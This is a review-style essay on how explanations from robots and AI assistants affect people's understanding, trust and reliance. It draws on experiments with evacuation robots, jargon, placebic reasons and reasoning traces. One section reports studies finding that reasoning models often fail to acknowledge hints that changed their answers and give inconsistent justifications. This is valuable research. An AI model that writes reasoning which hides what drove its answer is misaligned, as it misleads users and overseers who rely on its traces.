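Suppose the robot is 78% confident that a building is safe, which leaves a 22% chance of danger. If the penalty for dying is ten minutes, the expected loss from going in unprotected is 2.2 minutes, so a one-minute delay for protection is worthwhile. If the penalty is only three minutes, the expected loss is about 40 seconds, and the person should go straight in. The best response to the same statement from the robot therefore depends on the penalty. This calculation assumes that the robot's confidence figures are accurate.

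The user's role also affects which explanation is better. Confidence figures were enough for someone deciding whether to wear the gear, but a technician would need the sensor reports, because the confidence figures could not show that the camera was broken.

People who received explanations trusted the faulty robot almost as much as people trusted the perfect one. Their decisions had also improved, so this was not necessarily overtrust. Some of their trust may also have come from surviving the mission. Gurney and colleagues reanalysed data from this type of mission and found that people who made more correct decisions rated the same robot as more benevolent and honest, even after the researchers accounted for the type of robot and how often people followed its advice.

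Gurney and colleagues also describe a longer mission with 45 locations, in which the robot learned from its mistakes. People followed the robot more and made significantly more correct decisions when it explained its current recommendation and also told them what it had learned, such as whether it had changed its model after a mistake. Explaining the recommendation alone was not enough. If a system's error rate changes over time, people may need to know about those changes to rely on it well.

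### Emergencies

In an emergency, people have little time to check an explanation and a lot to lose if it is wrong. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, studied this in a simulated office. A robot first led people to a meeting room by an obviously inefficient route, circling some cubicles. An alarm then started a countdown, and people had to choose between the robot's exit and one that a crowd was running towards.

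In an earlier experiment that the researchers used for comparison, 12% of people followed the robot when it gave no message, and 22% did when it asked them to follow. This rose to 25% when the robot added "because I am a robot", 32% with "because I am an emergency robot" and 44% with "because I know the closest exit". The last two messages did significantly better than no message. The difference between the plain request and "because I am a robot" was not significant, so the experiment provides little evidence that an empty reason is better than none.

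The most persuasive message was not quite true, because both exits were equally far away, and it came from a robot that had just guided people poorly. The researchers observed reliance directly, but following the robot was no better than following the crowd. The rise in reliance from 12% to 44% therefore shows that the message persuaded people, not that it improved their judgement.

A second experiment, with 116 people, compared the 14-word closest-exit message with a 64-word message that described the emergency and how the robot would find an exit. The longer message persuaded 39% of people to follow the robot, compared with 42% for the shorter one, which was not a significant difference. People who received the longer message took 7.5 seconds longer to get out, in a simulation where evacuations typically took about half a minute. The test statistics for this delay are inconsistent, so its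 exact significance is unclear, but there was no sign that the longer message had a benefit to offset it.

An evacuation is the clearest case for a short explanation. Evacuees have no time to check whether the robot's camera works, so a description of it doesn't help them. But the short explanation has to be true, because they have no time to check the message either.

Even here, the danger was only simulated, and the researchers did not compare the same messages under high and low risk. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) reports that trust, perceived risk and workload can each influence how much people rely on a partly automated car. Drivers rated all three during simple drives in light traffic and harder ones that forced them into the opposite lane around a construction site, but the study did not vary explanations. An experiment that varied both the explanation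 and how serious a mistake would be, while keeping the available time constant, could test whether people facing greater danger need a different explanation or just have less time to read it.

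## Why can an explanation feel clear without improving understanding?

Many experiments on robots' explanations ask people whether they understood but don't test what they know. Psychologists have found that people often can't tell when an explanation has taught them nothing.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Someone may be sure that they know how a zipper works until they try to explain it. The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overestimate how well one could explain how something works. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002, with a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes:

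1. People learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

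People rated their own knowledge lower after trying to explain it. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation* (Wilson and Marsh, 2023) used a shorter version with 51 students, who explained five devices. The average rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54. Ratings fell further when students felt their explanation was incomplete or lacked important parts, and when it contained fewer causal links, in which one part acts on another. Students' judgments of their explanation's accuracy did not predict the fall. People may therefore notice what is missing from their knowledge more easily than what is wrong with it.

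Some of the fall in ratings may be a general loss of confidence rather than a discovery of particular gaps. In the first of three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell even for the five devices they had not explained. Trying to explain a zipper also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the formation of snow. Showing that the first ratings were too high would take a test of knowledge, because a lower second rating doesn't prove it.

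Meyers and colleagues list several possible causes of the illusion. People may notice a device's visible parts and forget the hidden ones, or mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that everyday language encourages the second mistake. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a person with a good functional model of a robot may believe they also have a structural one.

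What people try to explain also matters. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes a summary of experiments by Fernbach and colleagues on political policies. Explaining in detail how a policy would work reduced people's overestimates of their knowledge, but listing reasons for their preferences did not. People can thus have many reasons for preferring a policy without noticing that they don't know how it would work. The experiments did not test whether a robot's reasons have the same effect on listeners.

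### Satisfaction follows the feeling of learning

An explanation from someone else can produce a similar illusion. *Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) reports five studies on what makes explanations satisfying. People read answers to questions such as why some stars explode, then rated how satisfying each answer was and how much it had taught them. In three of the studies, they also took a multiple-choice test, wrote down what they remembered, or both.

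The table shows how strongly satisfaction was associated with each measure of learning. A value of 0.31 means that satisfaction was 0.31 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of learning.

| Measure of learning | People in study | Association with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| How much people felt they had learned | 396 | 0.31 |
| Multiple-choice score | 396 | −0.04, not significant |
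| Multiple-choice score, second study | 320 | 0.06, not significant |
| Accuracy of recall | 320 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy of recall, informative explanations | 525 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy of recall, uninformative explanations | 525 | −0.03, not significant |

The tests may have missed some learning. The multiple-choice test had only four questions, and people did not take it before reading, so their scores partly reflected what they already knew. Recalling an explanation also differs from using it to predict something. But the link with how much people felt they had learned was clearly stronger than any link with their test results.

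In the study of 525 people, some explanations included irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as facts about the brain in an explanation of a psychological effect. These details made explanations more satisfying and made people feel they had learned more, but did not improve recall. The increase in satisfaction disappeared once Liquin and Lombrozo accounted for how much people felt they had learned.

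In the last study, the researchers changed that feeling directly. They gave 101 people a sham assessment of how they learned best, then randomly labelled explanations as "high learning" or "low learning" for each person. People found the "high learning" explanations more satisfying by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Conversely, another 103 people felt that they had learned more from explanations labelled as highly satisfying.

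### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

Technical words can make an empty explanation more satisfying. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) report nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular answer, which only restates what it should explain, was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". The researchers either added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" to this answer or replaced its plain words with jargon. They did the same with complete answers, which described how crushing sugar produces static electricity and then light.

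The table shows how jargon changed average ratings on 7-point scales, in one experiment with 737 people and another with 733:

| Type of explanation | Change in satisfaction | Change in comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, jargon added | +0.68 | −0.10, not significant |
| Circular, jargon in place of plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Complete, jargon added | −0.08, not significant | −0.55 |
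| Complete, jargon in place of plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

People found circular explanations harder to comprehend but more satisfying when jargon replaced plain words. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume the jargon fills it. In support of this, people rated circular explanations with jargon as having fewer gaps than those without it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so people could not have been learning from the words' meanings.

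Suppose a robot stops in a corridor and reports "a motion-halt event in the navigation layer". The message means only that the robot stopped, but a supervisor might assume an engineer would find it informative. That assumption is sometimes reasonable, and Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon also made people more willing to consult experts. But it is a problem if the supervisor believes they now know why the robot stopped.

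Two exercises reduced how much jargon increased people's satisfaction with circular explanations. In one experiment, people tried to answer a follow-up question that required the missing information. In another, 512 people tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. Afterwards, satisfaction with the circular explanations that contained jargon fell by 0.42 points and satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly, but the ones with jargon were still more satisfying.

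### Reasons that carry no information

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives the listener no new information. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people would accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested such explanations from an AI agent. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for fictional people to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the correct ages after each one. A third of them received no explanation, a third received placebic ones and a third received informative ones. For someone who should wait until 70, the explanations were:

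- **Placebic:** claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run.
- **Informative:** this person has a long lifespan, so they should claim later to increase their monthly payments.

People then judged ten new cases without help. Their answers were off by an average of 2.52 years after informative explanations, 3.05 years after placebic ones and 2.87 years after none. Errors were significantly smaller after informative explanations than after placebic ones, but not significantly smaller than after none. Informative explanations did, however, significantly increase the bonuses people earned for accuracy compared with no explanations.

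Both groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a 7-point scale. Two of the three statements behind this rating were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration, so it partly measured liking. When people rated how much the explanations had helped them, the results established neither a difference between the groups nor equivalence. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings for this (r = −0.32), so the ratings had some value, but they couldn't reliably separate an informative explanation from an empty one.

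Placebic explanations, which give an empty reason, don't always please people either. In this experiment, people who received them were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who received no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues also describe mixed results from other studies. In a study by Eiband and colleagues, placebic explanations raised trust in a recommender as much as real ones did, but in a study by Liu, they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them.

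### Five weeks with a patrol robot

The same gap can grow while people work with a real robot. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants at a rehabilitation unit for mainly elderly patients. For five weeks, a robot patrolled the rooms and sent alerts to the staff's phones when it detected a fall, a patient standing alone or a closed door.

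The staff repeatedly answered six questions about the robot, such as what it does after finding a closed door and how it detects one. Each question had five options, so guessing would give a score of about 0.20. After each answer, they rated how sure they were. The researchers converted both results to a scale from 0 to 1. Nineteen people answered just before and just after an introductory tutorial:

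| Topic | Felt understanding | Tested understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Covered in the tutorial | 0.14 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.42 |
| Not covered in the tutorial | 0.16 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.30, not significant |

The tutorial taught people about the topics it covered, but it also made them more confident about topics it didn't mention. The two scores measure different things, so their trends are more informative than the gap between them at any one time.

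People who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app later felt that they understood the robot better. On topics they had no chance to learn about, more hours of use went with higher felt understanding (r = 0.30) but lower test scores (r = −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues suggest that people had formed plausible but wrong ideas about the robot that nothing had corrected. On topics they could have learned about, hours of use correlated strongly with confidence (r = 0.62) but not significantly with test scores (r = 0.10).

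These correlations come from 67 questionnaires, many of them from the same people, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 67 different people. Comparisons found no significant differences between people who had worked beside the robot for up to a week and those who had done so for at least a month. The results show that familiarity can create an illusion of understanding, but they do not show that explanations did so here, because the researchers did not vary the robot's explanations.

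Staff could get some of the missing information by pressing a button during an alert. For example, they could read that the robot assumes a door is closed when it finds no path into the room. But people who already feel that they understand have little reason to press the button. Gebellí and colleagues also warn that if people suddenly realize they don't understand the robot, they may become frustrated, lose trust in it and stop using it.

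### A robot that explains its moves

Explanations can also change how people see a robot without making it seem more capable. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people clips of two simulated humanoid robots playing a complex form of tic-tac-toe. For 61 people, one robot explained its moves, for example by saying that it had blocked its opponent, while the other only announced them. For the other 31, neither robot explained anything. People bet on the winner after each of three clips.

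People rated the explaining robots as more human-like than their opponents (p = 0.043) and as livelier than some of the robots that gave no explanations. Ratings of intelligence and competence did not differ significantly, and the explaining robots received about half of the bets (90 of 183).

This was a sensible judgement, because both robots chose their moves with the same trained program. A separate set of 12 rules generated the explanations, justifying each move after the program had chosen it. The robot that explained its moves also talked more, which may be why it seemed livelier. Ambsdorf and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the robots' play better, so a higher rating for human-likeness is not evidence of better understanding.

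### Why satisfaction still matters

Satisfaction still matters, since people may stop reading explanations they find useless. Satisfaction may also make people want to learn more, and Liquin and Lombrozo's results partly support this. People who found an explanation more satisfying were more curious about related questions (an association of 0.32), while the association with curiosity about unrelated questions was weaker (0.17). A supervisor satisfied with a robot's first answer may therefore be more likely to ask a second question.

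This evidence is correlational, and the researchers measured how curious people said they were, not what they went on to read. Satisfaction could also lead people to stop searching too early. Cruz and Lombrozo raise this possibility for answers from language models, which may learn to use jargon because people like it. Satisfaction is therefore worth measuring as a sign of whether people will keep reading, as long as researchers also measure what they learn from it.

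### What ratings alone can support

Ratings alone can overstate or understate how much an explanation improves understanding. Placebic explanations can satisfy people without teaching them anything. In contrast, the grouped details that Saribatur and colleagues tested improved accuracy without raising ratings. Trust and preference ratings also sometimes differed from each other in Winikoff's survey. The same caution applies to ratings of how helpful an AI assistant's explanations are.

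Researchers can make ratings more informative by giving one group a placebic explanation of similar length. If people rate the placebic explanation as highly as the real one, the ratings probably reflect the presence of an explanation more than its content. The order of questions matters too. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test. A robot study could therefore ask people to predict the robot's next action before asking how well they understand the robot.

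## How does an AI assistant's reasoning summary differ from a robot's explanation?

The coffee robot's program stores the goals, conditions and preferences it uses to choose an action, so the robot can explain why it fetched its card. An AI assistant that runs on a language model does not store a list of these. Its users can read only text that this model, or a second one, has written about the problem, and that text may not match the process that produced the answer.

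### Traces, summaries and justifications

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, based on all the text so far. A reasoning model first writes a working text, called the reasoning trace, and then its final answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, the company's model Claude uses its trace to restate the problem, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon what doesn't work. It then draws on the trace to write the answer.

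The trace can therefore affect the answer, much as a person's notes can. But it contains only what the model wrote down, not the large numerical calculation the model does to choose each word.

A reasoning summary is a shorter text based on the trace. At Anthropic, a different model writes it. The model that answers the question never receives the summary, so the summary, unlike the trace, can't have influenced the answer.

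A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer, without access to how the answer was produced. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how reasoning traces, summaries of those traces and post-hoc explanations for the same exam problems affect users' judgement. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved the problems and supplied the traces, GPT-4o-mini summarised them, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations, which argued for R1's answers.

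A user can also get a post-hoc explanation by asking the assistant why it gave an answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, another developer guide, describes a conversation in which each new turn keeps the earlier questions and answers but discards the reasoning. If the user then asks "Why?", the model has to work out a justification from the visible conversation. Anthropic's system can pass an encrypted copy of the trace back to the model in later turns, but the model still writes a new explanation, which may not match the trace.

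### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold the raw reasoning traces of the models they host. According to OpenAI's guide, as of June 2026, developers get a summary only if they request one. Google's models also return only the answer by default, according to *Gemini thinking* as of September 2026. Gemini's summaries can be empty, for example when a question needs little reasoning. In November 2026, Anthropic also hid the summary by default on Claude 5 and later models.

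These guides cover the services that developers use to build applications, so each developer decides whether users see a summary. The companies' own chat apps may show something different.

The companies hide traces for reasons unrelated to helping users understand. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes measures against distillation, or training one model to imitate another's output.

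People can still read the raw traces of models they run themselves, so researchers who study traces often use open models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the trace from the company's openly available gpt-oss models.

Two examples from the guides show how much summaries can differ. OpenAI's example question asks for the capital of France. Most of the summary is about the answer's style, including whether to add some of the charm of Paris. About the answer itself, it adds only that this is a well-known fact. Anthropic's example asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary lists the divisions:

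- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last nonzero remainder is 21, which is the answer. A reader can check this calculation without knowing whether the model reached its answer this way. So a summary can justify an answer well even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model produced it.

### Reading reasons off a plan

In Winikoff's method, when the coffee robot says that Ann was out, it is reporting a condition that its program tested and that ruled out the office plan. An engineer can check this by rerunning the program with Ann in and seeing whether the office plan becomes available. If a reasoning model's trace contains the sentence "Ann is out", that sentence may or may not have affected the answer.

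| Text | What it comes from | Could the text have affected the decision? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation from a goal-plan tree | The conditions and preferences that selected the action | No, but the factors it lists did | It can leave out the factor the user wanted |
| Reasoning trace | The model's writing before it answers | Yes | It can omit or misstate what caused the answer |
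| Reasoning summary | The trace | No | It can repeat the trace's faults and add its own |
| Post-hoc explanation | The question and the finished answer | No | It can make a wrong answer sound justified |

Not every robot has the advantage in the first row, because the source of the explanation matters more than whether the machine has a body. The game-playing robots in the experiment by Ambsdorf and colleagues chose moves with a trained program, while separate rules generated the explanations afterwards. A robot that uses a language model to write out its reasoning before it acts has the same problem as an assistant.

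Goal-plan trees also have a large disadvantage: someone has to write the goals, plans and conditions in advance, whereas a reasoning model can write a trace for a problem nobody planned for.

### The trace may not match the cause

Faithfulness is how closely a text about a model's reasoning matches what caused the model's output. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes it from validity, because a model can faithfully report reasoning that is wrong. A model can also write a correct argument that played no part in its output.

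Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by introducing something that changes the model's answer and checking whether it appears in the trace. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked the trace for an acknowledgement that the model had used it. On average, they found one in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

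Suppose someone asks an assistant where to get coffee and adds, "I'd guess the kitchen." The assistant recommends the kitchen, but would have recommended the shop without that remark. Its trace compares prices and distances and omits the remark. Every sentence about prices and distances may be true, so the trace could be sound but incomplete. It would also be unsound if it included the claim that price determined the recommendation.

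The hint experiment doesn't show that traces omit most of what matters, because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out and so has little need to write about the hint. A cause that requires several steps of calculation is probably harder to leave out. Both models are also from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants.

Other studies have found that reasoning models are more faithful than other language models, but have not found them completely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that don't produce traces, although that study used only hints that appealed to a user's opinion. Another study it reviews found that traces may be more faithful than the visible answers. If so, companies that hide traces may be hiding the more informative text.

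*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked if one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving plausible facts each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

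Reasoning traces contain information that can change a model's answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's trace to other models after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On a set of medical calculations, sharing a trace raised the rate at which models gave the same answer from 25% to 66%. Some of the extra agreement was on wrong answers, so the trace did more than help each model find the right one. The experiment does not show that a trace includes everything that influenced the answer.

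### The summary may not match the trace

Few researchers have measured what summaries leave out, partly because outsiders can't normally compare them with the hidden reasoning traces. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) estimates that Claude models' reasoning is about five times as long as the summaries, but some of the missing text may be repetition or abandoned attempts. Anthropic's guide says that summaries preserve the key ideas but gives no measurements.

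An omission from a summary could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. Suppose a reasoning trace contains a unit conversion for a drug dose, followed by two doubts about the conversion that are never resolved. The summary "Converted the dose and calculated the total" would be true, but it would leave out the best clue that the answer might be wrong.

A summary can omit a hint because the trace never mentioned it or because the summarizer dropped it. If traces mentioned the decisive hint in 39 of 100 cases, and the summarizer kept four out of five of those mentions, a reader of the summaries would see the hint in only about 31 cases. The four-out-of-five figure is hypothetical, because nobody has published the real one for the companies' summarizers. Researchers could estimate it for open models by summarizing traces that mention a hint and counting how many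 summaries still do, and the companies could do the same with their own traces.

### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

Even someone who can read the whole trace may not be able to tell how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could identify which sentence in a trace influenced a later one. They defined influence by deletion:

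*sentence A influences sentence B if deleting A, and keeping everything else before B, changes the meaning of B*

To apply this definition, the researchers had two open models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 easy school maths problems. They then took each trace through these steps:

1. Split the trace into sentences and choose a target sentence.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep the others.
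3. Have the model write the target sentence again from that point.
4. Have another language model rate how similar the old and new sentences are in meaning.

A rating of 2 or lower out of 10 counted as a change, and a rating of 8 or higher counted as no change. The researchers checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the ratings. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model might have written it again.

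In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants chose from four earlier sentences:

- **A:** an opening remark that James is doing sprints.
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres.
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** "First, let's understand the components here."

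The correct answer is C, although B looks right because it contains the distance. Without C, the model started planning instead of restating the distance, and its next sentence began with "So first, maybe I should find". Participants saw this replacement as a clue.

The researchers recruited 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree and gave each 50 such questions, with a bonus for high scores. On average, people answered 29% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best score was 48%. People typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and taking longer did not help. Education, a technical background and experience with AI made no significant difference either.

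The overall average combines very different results for different models. People answered 37.8% of the questions about DeepSeek R1 correctly but only 20.9% of those about Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. Some models' traces may be easier to read, but the gap may also come from the questions chosen, because each model had only about 25 and the analysis did not account for differences in difficulty.

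Levy and colleagues also checked whether people did better as a group. The most popular answer was right on 20 of the 50 questions (40%). Random choices would do that well only about 1.4% of the time, so the group's judgement contained some information, though it was wrong on most questions. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the majority vote was also right 40% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 42% for these questions, but the 40% in the results section must be correct, because 42% of 25 is not a whole number.

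### Does failing the test mean misreading the argument?

Deleting a sentence may change how a model phrases its next step without changing the logic. The sprint example suggests this, because "let me break this down" adds nothing to the calculation. Other questions that Levy and colleagues published strengthen this objection.

In one question, the model had to find 25% of 16. It divided 16 by 4 in the original target sentence, but after the deletion it multiplied 16 by 0.25 instead. This counted as a change, though both calculations give 4. Most participants got the question right, so a correct answer may show only that someone can predict the model's wording.

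In another, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. The target sentence multiplied 4 by 20. Most people chose the sentence that introduced the ratio, but the correct answer was the one that gave Seattle's number. The multiplication needs both facts, but deleting the first mention of the ratio made no difference because the trace repeated it just before the target. People who chose the first mention had probably understood the argument but overlooked the repetition.

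In a third example, the change is harder to dismiss as a difference in phrasing. The model had calculated the price of 16 glasses, and its next sentence was "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted "Okay, let's see" from the start of the trace, the model stated the total instead of questioning it. A reader would not expect this from the meaning of the deleted words, and most people had chosen a sentence about the price of a glass. However, the researchers looked only at the next sentence, so the model might have checked its work later.

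The procedure could also exaggerate small effects. The researchers had the models always choose the most likely next word, which keeps random variation out of the comparison. But if two continuations are almost equally likely, a trivial deletion can change which one the model chooses.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address some of these problems by having a model continue from the same point many times and comparing the results. They found that artificial edits to a trace had small and unstable effects on decisions, compared with selecting from continuations that the model wrote itself. Because a model may repeat a deleted step later, they generate new continuations until the deleted content does not reappear before measuring the effect on the output. This comes closer to measuring whether an idea mattered to the final answer, which Levy and colleagues did not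 test.

The objection therefore holds against the claim that people misread the argument in a trace. Someone can follow every step of the sprint calculation, and notice any mistake in it, without knowing that a filler phrase changed the next sentence. But participants knew they had to predict the effect of a deletion, and they even saw part of the result. Their scores show that reading these traces did not let them predict how the model would respond to a change.

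Someone who knows that the coffee robot went to the kitchen because Ann was out can work out that the office plan would become available again if she returned. A reasoning trace may not let a reader make even a simple prediction like this. Outside researchers can't easily find out whether the same is true of Claude or ChatGPT, because the deletion test requires the full trace and a way to restart the model partway through it.

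## Does showing more of an assistant's reasoning make people rely on it more?

Reading a model's reasoning can persuade people to accept its answer, even though they may not be able to tell which parts of the reasoning shaped that answer. In a large experiment on hiring, people agreed with an AI more often when they saw its reasoning, even when they had important information that the AI lacked. The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning is more persuasive.

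### Hiring with a fact the AI lacks

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. For each job candidate, they went through these steps:

1. They saw the candidate's ratings from 1 to 5, along with ten past candidates and whether the company had hired them.
2. They decided whether to hire the candidate.
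3. They saw the AI's recommendation, with or without its reasoning.
4. They made a final decision.

Participants earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, first or final. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, followed by its recommendation. A second group also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs.

For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI had the same two ratings, education and experience. For the next 20, people also had a rating for personality fit. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating, which mattered more than either of the others:

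*hiring score = education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit*

A higher score made "hire" more likely to be the correct decision. Moving from 1 to 5 on personality fit added 6 points, compared with 4 for education and 4.8 for experience. The researchers chose these weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the third rating and less accurate than people who had it.

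| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person also has personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from personality fit (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

When people had a rating that the AI lacked, both brief and extensive reasoning significantly increased their agreement with the AI (p < 0.001) and reduced the accuracy they gained from that rating (p = 0.042 for brief reasoning and 0.002 for extensive). When people and the AI had the same information, only extensive reasoning significantly increased agreement (p = 0.005), though the effect of brief reasoning fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). The researchers call agreement "trust", but it measures reliance.

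### Why the extra agreement was overreliance

For the first 20 candidates, agreeing more with the AI was reasonable because the AI was more accurate than people working alone, and seeing its reasoning modestly improved their accuracy. For the next 20, people had the most important rating, personality fit, and knew that the AI lacked it. The AI's reasoning contained no information about personality fit, but seeing it still made people less willing to overrule the AI. They rejected 22.7% of its recommendations when it showed no reasoning, 18.7% when it showed brief reasoning and 18.3% when it showed extensive reasoning.

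This happened even though people had to commit to their own answer first, which usually reduces overreliance. People still used what they knew. Every group agreed with the AI less when people had the extra rating, and even the group shown extensive reasoning kept more than four-fifths of the accuracy gain.

The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had reported separately how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations. The accuracy gain is also an imperfect measure, because it is the difference in accuracy between the two sets of candidates. Reasoning improved accuracy on the first set, so the gain was smaller partly because accuracy started higher.

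### Did the length of the reasoning matter?

Agreement with the AI did not differ significantly between people shown brief reasoning and those shown extensive reasoning, and Chen and colleagues conclude that shortening the reasoning does not solve the problem. But both groups read versions rewritten by a language model rather than the AI's original reasoning, which was too long to read for every candidate.

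The researchers asked for three reasons supporting the decision in the extensive version, written as if the AI were still deciding. They asked for only the first line of argument in the brief version and ruled out endings such as "difficult to decide". Any doubts in the original reasoning could easily have been lost.

One of the study's examples shows what might have been missing. The candidate had a 1 for education and a 3 for experience, and the AI recommended rejection. The brief explanation, about 60 words long, was that the company had rejected someone with the same experience and a 4 for education. The extensive explanation, about 180 words long, included two more arguments for rejection.

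However, the ten past decisions did not follow a clear pattern. Two candidates both had a 3 for education and a 2 for experience, but the company had hired one and rejected the other. It had also hired someone with a 4 for education and a 2 for experience, but rejected people with the same education rating and higher experience ratings of 3 and 4. These conflicts suggest that education and experience were not enough to predict the decision. Reasoning that discussed the conflicts might have reminded people to use the personality rating.

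The experiment therefore compared one supporting argument with three. To find out what happens when people also see the doubts, researchers would have to compare raw traces with rewritten ones, as Palod and colleagues did for exam problems.

The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that brief and extensive reasoning had the same effect, and the researchers report no test of equivalence. Their p-values imply a standard error of about one percentage point for the difference in accuracy gains between two groups. The gain was 1.2 points smaller with extensive reasoning than with brief reasoning, so the true gain with extensive reasoning could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points smaller to about 1 point larger. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of length as large as the 2-point difference between brief reasoning and none.

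In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) provide better evidence that a shorter text can be as persuasive as a longer one. They had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that people believed, and measured belief on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Telling the AI to be as brief as possible cut its side of the conversation from an average of 1,226 words to 588. Belief fell by 13.8 points with the shorter replies and 10.9 with the normal ones.

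The analysis favoured no difference between shorter and normal replies by about four to one, and suggested that shorter replies were at most about 1.5 points less effective. By contrast, when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI's facts and arguments therefore mattered more than the length of its replies.

### Longer explanations and confidence

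*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer effect of length, but it measured confidence rather than reliance. Its 301 participants estimated the probability that a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions were right. Depending on the model, only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

Of these people, 179 saw explanations that varied in both length and stated certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". The typical lengths depended on the model:

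- **Answer only:** 9 words, with no reasons.
- **Short explanation:** 24 to 34 words.
- **Long explanation:** 64 to 115 words.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers alone, and even more confident in answers with long explanations. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are if there is a real difference than if there is none. It was over 100 for short explanations compared with answers alone, and 25 for long explanations compared with short ones.

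Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50. The average score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with answers alone, and the analysis favoured no difference by about four to one. Longer explanations seem to have made people more confident in right and wrong answers alike.

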